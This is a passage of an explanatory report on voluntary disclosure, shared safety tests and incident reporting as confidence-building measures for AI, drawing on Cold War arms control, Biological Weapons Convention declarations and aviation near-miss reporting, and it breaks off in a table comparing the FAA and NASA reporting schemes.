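# Voluntary disclosure, shared safety tests and incident reporting as confidence-building measures for AI

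## What confidence-building measures are and how disclosure can create trust

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that parties who distrust each other take to make their conduct easier to see and predict. In the classic example, a government tells its neighbours about a large military exercise weeks before the troops move, and lets foreign officers watch. The term comes from Cold War diplomacy. Governments have since adopted similar measures for biological research, outer space and computer security, and since about 2021 researchers, companies and diplomats have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI).

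A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each company knows a lot about its own tests, safeguards and accidents but little about anyone else's. Governments often know only somewhat more about them, and the public knows less than either. A developer that wants to spend another three months on testing may decide not to if it suspects that its rivals will skip theirs. Companies might ease that suspicion by voluntarily publishing safety information, testing models by common methods, and reporting failures to one another. Whether these practices work depends largely on what outsiders can check.

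### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders both worried that a nuclear war might start through accident or misunderstanding. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe how they responded in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two governments set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, neither of which took ships or missiles out of service. The 1972 agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and provided for regular consultation.

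The term "confidence-building measures" (CBMs) came into use in Helsinki in 1975, when 35 states (the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania) signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The Act included a short document on CBMs, in which signatories agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Announcing smaller manoeuvres and inviting observers were voluntary. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which exempted most of its territory, and the document gave no one the right to inspect.

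The signatories spent the next decade trying to close those gaps. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the negotiating history along with the text. In 1983, at a follow-up meeting in Madrid, they agreed that the next measures had to matter militarily, cover Europe as far as the Urals and allow verification, which means that others can check whether a statement is true without relying on the party that made it. Talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and stalled for eighteen months over their purpose. The Soviet side wanted declarations of peaceful intent, while NATO wanted notices, observers and inspections. A substantial result became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspection on its own soil. The delegates stopped the conference clock to meet their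 deadline of 19 September and finished on the 22nd.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days | 42 days |
| Threshold | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | a strip 250 km deep | everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | at the host's choice | compulsory invitation above 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | none | on request, with no right of refusal |

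The inspections in the last row made the biggest difference. A state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The neighbour had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, and their report went to every participating government. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and sensitive installations stayed closed. Even with these limits, 48 hours was long enough to find something as large as an army. According to *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, no state could mass forces for any purpose without prompt accountability and compulsory inspection.

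The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of data. *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) states that it applies to all 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference. Each state reports once a year on its forces, main weapon systems, military budget and planned manoeuvres, and others can verify the information through inspections and visits, according to the Foreign Office.

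Updating the Vienna Document has been harder than writing it. The latest revision, in 2011, ended eleven years of deadlock, according to the OSCE article *Vienna Document 2011*. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an update to cover military AI is unlikely soon because Russia's war against Ukraine has eroded the trust needed to negotiate. Measures meant to build trust require some trust before anyone will agree to them or improve them.

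### Limits on arms, and degrees of obligation

An arms limit restricts what a state may have or use, while a CBM mostly changes what other states know. The Stockholm rules let the Soviet Union own any number of tanks but required it to give notice before an exercise involving 300 or more. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces and combat aircraft. The two kinds of agreement work well together, since a cap achieves little if other states cannot count the weapons it covers. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, treats the conventional forces treaty, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty (which let states fly observation aircraft over one another) as mutually reinforcing.

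The distinction between confidence-building measures and arms limits is not always clear. The Stockholm text restricted conduct as well as requiring disclosure, because it forbade exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless the host had listed them in its calendar the year before. But it did not limit the size of armies. Similarly, a government or company could in principle adopt every AI measure discussed here without giving up a model, a chip or a research programme. That makes these measures easier to accept than limits, but it also restricts what they can achieve.

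Measures also differ in how strongly they bind. Under a purely voluntary measure, such as the Helsinki invitation to observers, each party chooses whether to act. A politically binding measure is one that a government has promised publicly but that no court can enforce, though other governments can protest, retaliate or stop cooperating if the promise is broken. A legally binding measure is set out in a treaty or a statute, and breaking it is unlawful. The Helsinki Final Act was a political commitment without legal force, as the U.S. Department of State notes, and the Stockholm text describes its own measures as politically binding. No state could refuse a Stockholm inspection, even though no court could enforce that commitment. A measure can thus combine weak legal force with strong verification, which people sometimes overlook when they dismiss it as "only voluntary".

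However, the lack of legal force has drawbacks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the usual ones: states apply the measures selectively, deceive one another, or change course after a change of government. But states that would have refused a treaty have at times joined because the measures were not binding. A voluntary practice can also become expected over time. Puscas's longer 2024 report of the same title describes stern political reactions when states abruptly dropped decades-old reporting, for instance to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

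Diplomats disagree about whether confidence-building measures (CBMs) help bring about binding law or replace it. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Puscas found that a number of states insisted CBMs must not substitute for a binding instrument, while others saw them as a worthwhile goal in themselves. The United Kingdom replied that a treaty would need CBMs anyway to work. States tended to take positions that matched what they already wanted from the talks, which is a reason to discount both positions a little.

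The record outside Europe is mixed. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought along their disputed Himalayan border in 2020 despite a set of border CBMs. Yet both sides mostly avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements, which probably reduced the death toll, according to the CNAS paper. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but the encounters continued. In computer security, states have struggled to agree on basic definitions, and some wanted to avoid limits on their own actions. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that CBMs depend on shared interests. Their conclusion is sound, and a simple game later on makes it precise.

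### Proposals for AI, 2021 to 2024

In a January 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre worried that militaries afraid of falling behind would cut short the testing of AI systems and field unreliable ones, each because it expected the others to do the same. They called this a "race to the bottom" on safety. They offered several remedies as ideas to examine, without endorsing them outright. These included publishing how a military tests its AI without revealing what the system can do, agreeing on international testing standards, and creating an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. The proposals covered disclosure, common tests and some handling of incidents, but they were meant for military systems such as drones and warships.

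They also saw the main technical obstacle, which is that nobody can tell from outside how a machine's software will decide. Their partial solution was to write rules about behaviour that a neighbour can observe, such as whether a drone fires first or keeps out of an agreed zone.

In 2023 the idea moved from armies to companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out six measures that came of it:

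- crisis hotlines between governments;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, which are a developer's published accounts of a model's uses, limits and test results;
- content provenance and watermarks, which mark AI-made text, images or video so that a forgery is less likely to inflame a crisis;
- joint red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous abilities, and table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse an emergency;
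- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

According to the proceedings, a system card tells readers about a model without giving them access to it, which protects the developer's secrets, but outsiders have trouble verifying what the card says. This is partly for a technical reason. Cards often described the base model, while the public could use only a version with further safety training, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. Shoker and colleagues also point out that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' abilities. They therefore wanted system cards to be combined with joint red teaming.

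Sharing evaluations would let developers test their safeguards in the same way. One example is a common set of requests that a model should refuse, such as questions about biological or chemical weapons. Small developers that cannot hire a panel of weapons experts would gain most. American arms-export rules make sharing harder because they restrict some of the information that a serious test would contain. A set of known dangerous questions also cannot cover dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

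The participants left most questions about incident reporting open, including which model behaviours should count as incidents, why a company would join, and how to ensure that reports are accurate while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. As of April 2023, public incident databases relied mainly on journalism. Other industries use anonymous reports and trusted third parties, and the participants thought AI might do the same, but someone would have to pay for staff.

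The two papers have one substantive disagreement, about whether it is safe to share safety knowledge with a rival. Shoker and colleagues treat performance and safety as separate lines of research, so that rivals can cooperate on safety and keep their performance research to themselves. Horowitz and Scharre are more cautious. They warn that an adversary that learns to test its weapons better ends up with weapons that work better, so a government has to decide whether it fears a reliable enemy system more than an unreliable one. Which view is right seems to depend on what is shared. A list of questions that a chatbot should refuse adds little to what the chatbot can do, whereas a method for finding out why a drone misidentifies its targets helps its developer build a better drone. Much safety work on frontier models falls somewhere between these cases, because customers also pay for reliability.

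After the 2022 framing paper, UNIDIR published a catalogue of risks in October 2023. It separated faults of the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity, how people and machines work together) from dangers to international security (miscalculation, escalation, proliferation). At a closed UNIDIR workshop in late May 2024, government delegates from all the UN's regional groups gave ten possible confidence-building measures separate scores from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact.

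Promising to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Sharing good practice in testing and evaluation scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Agreeing on principles for high-risk uses, possibly in politically binding documents, had the highest impact score, 3.6, but scored 3.2 for acceptability. A new international mechanism for exchanges on safety scored only 2.8 for acceptability, and a new group of governmental experts 2.5. Puscas cautions that the figures illustrate one consultation and do not represent all member states, and the gaps between them are small. Still, it is believable that delegates liked talking and sharing advice, and became less keen as the level of commitment increased. None of the ten options involved a state publishing test results for a particular system.

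For military AI, that omission is probably realistic. A state that has fielded an advanced system will not readily tell its adversaries where the system fails, and Miotto expects rivals to refuse system cards for that reason. He suggests asking about doctrine, budgets and the deployment of hardware instead. If a neighbour sends an AI-guided drone along the border, knowing why it is there matters more than knowing how good its software is. Developers of frontier models can disclose more than militaries can, because they sell to the public and have customers, investors and regulators to reassure.

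### Who has to trust whom

This report covers three of the six measures from the 2023 workshop: system cards and similar safety reports, shared tests, and incident sharing. These measures have several audiences, some better equipped than others.

A rival company reads a safety report to decide how cautious it can be. It has the expertise to spot a weak test but no right to inspect the other firm. A government can pass a law requiring companies on its own soil to give it access, but for foreign companies it depends on what they publish, on intelligence, and on what the foreign government passes along. The foreign government's information may be poor because, as participants at the 2023 workshop pointed out, officials cannot give assurances about capabilities they do not know exist within their own borders. Civil society (independent researchers, journalists, campaign groups) and the wider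 public are in the weakest position. They cannot send inspectors or offer restraint of their own in exchange, so they rely on what companies publish and on people who can check it for them.

The Stockholm arrangement was simpler than disclosure by AI developers. All the parties were states with armies, each state both disclosed and inspected, and they were checking things like tank columns. How careful an AI developer is depends on its test protocols, staffing, security and decisions made in meetings, and outsiders can see at most a little of this.

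### When a report changes a rival's mind

A small game shows what a disclosure has to do. Two developers each choose between restraint (more testing, a slower release) and racing. In each cell, the first number is what developer A gets and the second is what developer B gets, in arbitrary units.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

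Two AI developers both do best if both hold back. But a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, so each would rather race than be the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

Suppose A believes with probability *p* that B is careful and will therefore show restraint. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. If A has no idea whether B is careful and starts at *p* = 0.5, its expected payoff is 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. A therefore races, even though it would prefer that neither did.

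Now B publishes a safety report. How far this should move A depends on who publishes such reports. Say that careful developers publish one 90% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time, because a report is good publicity and nobody checks it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

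The report gives A good reason to trust B more, but the increase is too small to change A's choice. With A's trust in B at 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 to A and racing is worth 2.6, so A still races.

Suppose independent testers now examine the claims, and a careless developer gets a passable report past them only 10% of the time, while the careful developer's figure stays at 90%. The probability that a developer with a passable report is careful becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Restraint is now worth 3.6 to A and racing 2.9, so A holds back. The report's text may be the same in both cases, but the checks make it harder for a careless developer to produce.

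The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. If A starts from even odds, the ratio has to exceed 2 before A changes its behaviour. With careful developers at 90%, the careless figure must therefore be below 45%. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, but the required ratio rises quickly as A's initial trust falls. If A starts from a belief of 0.15 instead of 0.5, even the checked report raises it only to about 0.61, and A keeps racing. Rivals who begin in deep distrust need either much better checks or several pieces of evidence.

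Pieces of evidence add up if they are independent. Two independent, unchecked reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would take A from 0.5 to about 0.69, just over the threshold. But two reports from the same company are far from independent, because a developer willing to gloss over one set of results will gloss over the next. A test by a different body, or an incident report confirmed by a third party, is therefore stronger evidence than another report from the same company.

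The game leaves out B's doubts about A. A careful B that doubts A may race too, so one-sided openness can fail where mutual openness would succeed. More seriously, the example assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If the reward for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, A should race even if it were certain that B is careful, because mutual restraint would bring only 4. Only rules or penalties could then change A's choice, and even a well-checked report would not. This is the shared-interest condition from the diplomatic record. Which game frontier developers face is disputed, and the answer may well change as the commercial or military prize for being first grows.

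### The argument that everyone will disclose

A also learns from silence. In the example without checks, 10% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones publish nothing, so silence lowers A's belief that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.2. A careful developer therefore has good reason to publish. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, writing on warranties and product quality, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately used this kind of reasoning to conclude that, under the right conditions, everybody with something to disclose will disclose it without a law requiring them to.

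In a simple model, every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing and does so. The silent developers now all score below 50, so outsiders assume they average 25, and those between 25 and 50 also gain by publishing. The assumed score for silent developers drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, outsiders correctly assume that a developer that stays silent has the worst score.

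If this described AI, governments could leave safety reporting to the companies. It rests on three assumptions, though, and each one is doubtful here.

Grossman's and Milgrom's models assume that a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. If a developer with a score of 20 can just as easily announce 90, outsiders learn to ignore announcements, and a developer that truly scores 90 gains nothing by making one. System cards have this problem when no outsider can reproduce their results. A developer can also mislead readers without lying, by running ten tests and publishing only the seven that went well. Readers who know there were ten will assume the worst about the missing three, but readers who don't know won't notice that anything is missing. Common tests help because a fixed, public list of tasks makes a missing result visible.

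Disclosure also has drawbacks for the developer. A detailed report may give away trade secrets, reveal weak safeguards to attackers, or supply a plaintiff with evidence. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 20 points on the same scale, a developer that scores 40 is left with 20 after publishing. That is also the average score of everyone below 40, so the developer gains nothing by publishing. Unravelling stops there, and the bottom two-fifths stay silent. If the loss is 50 points or more, nobody publishes. In practice the loss varies from one developer to another, which makes silence harder to interpret, because a silent company may have a poor record or may just have more valuable secrets. Confidential reporting and legal protection for those who report honestly are ways to reduce these losses.

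*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) identified the remaining gap. Investors cannot tell whether a silent company manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so a manager can withhold bad news without revealing that there is any. In the scoring example, suppose a quarter of developers never ran the tests and cannot prove that they didn't. Outsiders then have to allow for the possibility that a silent developer is an untested one of average quality. The process now stops at a score of about 33, with developers above that publishing their results and those below it staying silent, like the untested. Half of all developers are then silent, and half of those are withholding bad results. The smaller the untested share, the fewer bad results can stay hidden. If only one developer in nine has no results, the cut-off falls to 25.

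Dye's problem is worst for incidents. Model releases are public, so outsiders can notice when a safety report is missing, but they don't know how many failures a company had last year. A company that reports none may have had none, failed to notice them, or withheld them. Readers can't tell which unless they can independently check whether the company was looking for failures.

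## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

In September 1986, delegates in Stockholm agreed to allow foreign inspections of conventional forces. The same month, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) met in Geneva and agreed to a much weaker measure, yearly declarations. The BWC, which entered into force in 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but the treaty gives them no right to inspect one another. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, which in 1986 included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

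Inspectors would also have had a harder job than under the Stockholm agreement. A weapons laboratory can fit inside one building, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. By 1986 members also had reason for doubt because anthrax had killed more than 60 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from the laboratory, but foreigners could not go there to check.

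The Geneva conference asked members to send one another information every year, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". It chose four topics and left the details to experts from 39 states, who drew up the first forms in the spring of 1987, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty. The conference called the measures politically binding, and members have disagreed ever since about whether that requires them to file a return each year.

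### What states report

In 1991 the members widened the exchange to cover biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They also added a cover sheet on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". In 2011 they dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, but the forms have otherwise changed little since 1991.

| Form | What a state reports | Added |
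|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Name, location and general work of laboratories with the highest safety standards, or that specialise in work related to the treaty | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National programmes for defence against biological weapons | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, or poisonings by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
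| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine plants | 1991 |

The Sverdlovsk outbreak illustrates the purpose of Form B. Only Form F lets a state admit to having worked on biological weapons, and it covers past programmes. To declare a current offensive programme, a state would have to admit in writing that it is breaking the treaty.

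Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. The support unit posts it on a website where all members can read it, and the filing state decides whether the public can read it too. About 65% of the returns received by August 2025 were restricted to governments. Britain, Germany and Switzerland have long published theirs, while Belgium and the United States have filed both a public version and a restricted one.

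### Who files, and who reads

Seventeen states filed declarations in 1987. The number rose to 52 in 1996, fell to 35 in 2003 and then climbed slowly. Participation first reached half the membership in 2021, with 92 returns, and has grown faster since. Richard Guthrie's *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) lists 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed for that year, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit expected a new record by the end of the year.

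Many states file their returns late. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in August 2025 that 67 states had met that year's April deadline, up from 39 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, transcript). At least a third of the returns received by then had missed the deadline. The number of states that had never filed had fallen from 62 to 35 in five years, which Feakes attributed largely to training. His unit had trained 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022. Voluntary donations paid for most of this outreach, and he warned that the gains could be reversed if they stopped.

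Many states still do not file, and the unit has heard little from them about why. Officials elsewhere describe a shortage of staff and time, and in many countries the person who fills in the forms has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. Bhutan's delegates said the main obstacle was resources, not political will, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). That explanation seems right for most small states, though a state with something to hide would also give it.

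The returns have fewer readers than writers. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit asked officials responsible for the treaty in their own countries how often they looked at other states' returns. Of the 60 or so who answered, 29% never did, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% (about four people) regularly. The sample was small, and Feakes did not present it as representative. But the returns are part of these officials' job, so other parts of government probably read them even less.

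The returns are also hard to use. Until 2006 the UN printed them as a single volume, typically more than 1,000 pages long and untranslated, in a mixture of six languages. A searchable website with machine translation has since replaced the volume. But the support unit publishes only basic statistics on who filed and has no mandate to analyse the returns, so each government has to read them itself, and few have the staff to do so.

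This weakens the incentive to file carefully. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people, 38 of them from national delegations, between May 2023 and January 2024 for *BWC confidence-building measures*. Many worried about missing or inaccurate information, and several thought states would share nothing incriminating and little that was not already available elsewhere. Some errors are innocent. States define "biodefence" differently, translate key terms differently, or reuse last year's return without updating it. Nobody has the job of asking a state about a gap, so readers often can't tell whether an error is deliberate.

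Some of the questions are also out of date. Form A often doesn't cover laboratories below the top safety level, though scientists can do worrying research in them. Modern methods need less space and fewer staff, so floor area reveals less than it did. News of an unusual outbreak usually appears online long before a state reports it on Form B. Several interviewees wanted descriptions of research programmes instead of lists of buildings and publications. But longer forms would take more work, and some states might stop filing them.

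Shearer and colleagues conclude that the measures have not had a meaningful impact on confidence in compliance. Their interviewees were more positive, and generally thought that the returns contribute something. However, most of the delegations interviewed file regularly, so the sample leans towards people who already think the exercise worthwhile. Interviews also can't establish how many returns are false, because that requires independent knowledge of what a state was doing. The best-documented case is the Soviet Union.

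### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union filed a return every year from 1987 until it broke up, and Russia has filed every year since. Russia is one of only nine states with a return for every year in the support unit's table, which runs to 2021.

During the first of those years, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct it in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The government had expanded the programme in the 1970s, just as the treaty was coming into force. Military laboratories did part of the work, and much of the rest belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

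The Soviet government had little need to lie directly on the early forms. Until the 1991 revision they covered laboratories, outbreaks, publications and scientific contacts, with no question about weapons programmes or even biodefence. A state could give the true address of a weapons laboratory and describe its work as vaccine research. Foreign governments would learn where a high-security laboratory was, which is useful to an intelligence service that already has suspicions, but not what the laboratory was for. The Sverdlovsk outbreak did not have to be reported on Form B because it had happened years before the first reporting period.

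The programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the work to British intelligence. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including chambers suited to testing how germs spread through the air after an explosion. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, helped receive the visitors. He defected in 1992, and in *Biohazard* (1999) he describes how the staff had prepared the sites to mislead them.

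The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Boris Yeltsin's new Russian government acknowledged the programme within months. In May 1992 Yeltsin told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed this independently in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

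In its 1992 return, Russia also used the new Form F to declare an offensive programme that had run from 1946, the earliest date the form covers, to March 1992. But a new government had already decided to admit to the programme, and there is no reason to think the old one would have answered the same question truthfully. The declaration was also incomplete. Russia agreed in September 1992 to let British and American experts visit its non-military sites, with military sites to follow, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and the military laboratories never opened. American officials have since complained repeatedly that Russia's returns do not show what became of the programme.

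The Soviet Union filed a return every year, as an honest state would. As in the earlier two-developer example, the likelihood ratio for filing was therefore about 1, and a return should not have changed anyone's view of whether a state was complying. Counting returns, which is most of what the support unit is allowed to do, cannot distinguish an honest state from one that is cheating. Reading the contents carefully might have helped slightly, since a large laboratory with few publications is a reason for suspicion. Even so, it took a witness from inside the programme to confirm the suspicion.

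### The protocol that failed

To close this gap, the treaty's members set up a negotiating group in 1994 to write a legally binding protocol. By 2001, the draft combined compulsory declarations with routine visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. It would have brought the treaty much closer to the Stockholm model.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop its work. Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) that some delegates wanted to carry on without the Americans and could have done so if the group had not required consensus.

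The American objection had some merit, because routine visits would have gone to sites that a state had declared, and a state that was cheating could do its weapons work elsewhere. Supporters of the protocol could answer that hiding an entire site from foreign intelligence is harder than writing a false description of a known one. The Soviet case gives some support to both sides. The visitors in 1991 found things that their hosts could not explain, but only after a defector had told the visitors' governments what to look for.

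Without the protocol, the yearly returns remained the treaty's only formal tool for transparency. Feakes reminded members in 2025 that the returns are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. The word "declaration" is also misleading, because in arms control it usually means a legally binding statement that inspectors can check.

### What the returns are good for

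Defenders of the system mostly point instead to its benefits within the country making the declaration. To fill in the forms, an official has to find out which laboratories handle dangerous germs, which ministry regulates them and what the army is doing. Many governments don't know all of this until they ask. Delegates told Shearer and colleagues that the work had shown them gaps in their own laws and put them in touch with people in other agencies. Ministries that rarely discuss biological weapons have to talk at least once a year. A country gets these benefits even if no foreign government reads or believes its declaration.

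Returns also help states that want assistance find states that can offer it. Interviewees from poorer countries and from countries building up their biotechnology industries considered this especially important. This benefit may explain more of the recent rise in filing than any change in trust between governments.

The argument most relevant to trust is that a return gives other governments a starting point for questions. If a state lists three high-security laboratories and a scientific paper mentions a fourth, a diplomat can ask about the difference. Successive returns also show when a programme grows or disappears. But someone has to read the returns and have a setting in which to raise what they find. In the workshop poll, 77% of those who answered saw value in discussing returns collectively. Members have no regular meeting to do this, so any questions go through private diplomatic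 channels.

Outside researchers can help examine the returns. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of campaigners and academics, used public returns, scientific literature and official documents to compile country reports in its *BioWeapons Monitor*, launched in 2010. Such groups can compare what a state declares with what its scientists publish, and say openly what a diplomat might not. However, only 31 of the 104 returns that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023 were public, and a restricted return is as hard for outsiders to interpret as a company's lack of disclosure.

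### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group covers seven topics, including the yearly returns, and again decides by consensus. A draft from August 2025 proposed training in how to prepare returns, a gradual route for states filing for the first time, and a process for reviewing the forms. The support unit would also have compiled factual information from the returns. Switzerland liked that idea because members could then follow trends in what the returns contained as well as in how many states filed them. Iran wanted assurance that the unit would not use open sources, which would have ruled out the most obvious way to check a return.

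The choice of questions is also political. Russia wants a new form for military biological work that states carry out abroad. It has accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine both deny. Several of Shearer's interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated. One wanted the information in principle but feared it would be used for disinformation.

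The group was due to finish in December 2025, but by then delegates had agreed on about half the text. That month's annual meeting of members was planned for three days but ended on the first because of Russian procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States used the occasion to propose using AI to help verify compliance with the treaty, although many details were unresolved.

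Talks went better in August 2026, and on the 21st delegates agreed on the whole section on confidence-building measures. The United States and Iran had both earlier asked for more time to study a compromise on changes to the forms. By then, delegates had settled 93.5% of the full text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some points on verification, sanctions and funding were still open. Each section remains provisional until members accept the whole text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

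The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The forms would remain in place if the process collapsed, because they rest on the decisions of 1986 and 1991. An agreement would probably make them easier to fill in and might get more people to read them, but states would still have to negotiate verification.

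## Near-miss reporting in civil aviation

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport, outside Washington, because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. The aircraft was in cloud and about 44 nautical miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown on the side view of his chart. The overhead view showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for the area farther from the airport. He noticed that figure on the way down but decided it did not apply to him. The Boeing 727 hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

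Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach but missed the mountain. The pilots realised their mistake only after landing, and reported it to a programme United had started that January, which promised anonymity and no punishment. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the airline's staff then contacted the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. The airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, and sent a reminder to its own crews. Nobody had a way to pass the warning on to pilots at other airlines.

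Witnesses told the investigators that pilots and controllers often kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. But the NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years that crews could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The US Air Force and TWA had both pointed this out.

### Why the regulator handed the system to NASA

The FAA set up a reporting scheme within five months of the crash and ran it itself. By August 1975 it had agreed to hand the scheme to NASA, which opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the body that could punish them. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, and its researchers wanted the data on human error. The FAA pays for most of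 the system.

The rules have also changed between the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) and the current version (2021).

| | FAA scheme, 1975 | NASA system today |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | the FAA | NASA |
| Deadline for immunity | 5 days | 10 days |
| Names | kept private on request, as far as the law allowed | NASA removes them, except in reports of accidents and crimes |
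| Who escapes a penalty | anyone involved in the violation | the person who files the report |
| Exceptions | reckless flying, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes, accidents | deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence, an earlier violation within five years |

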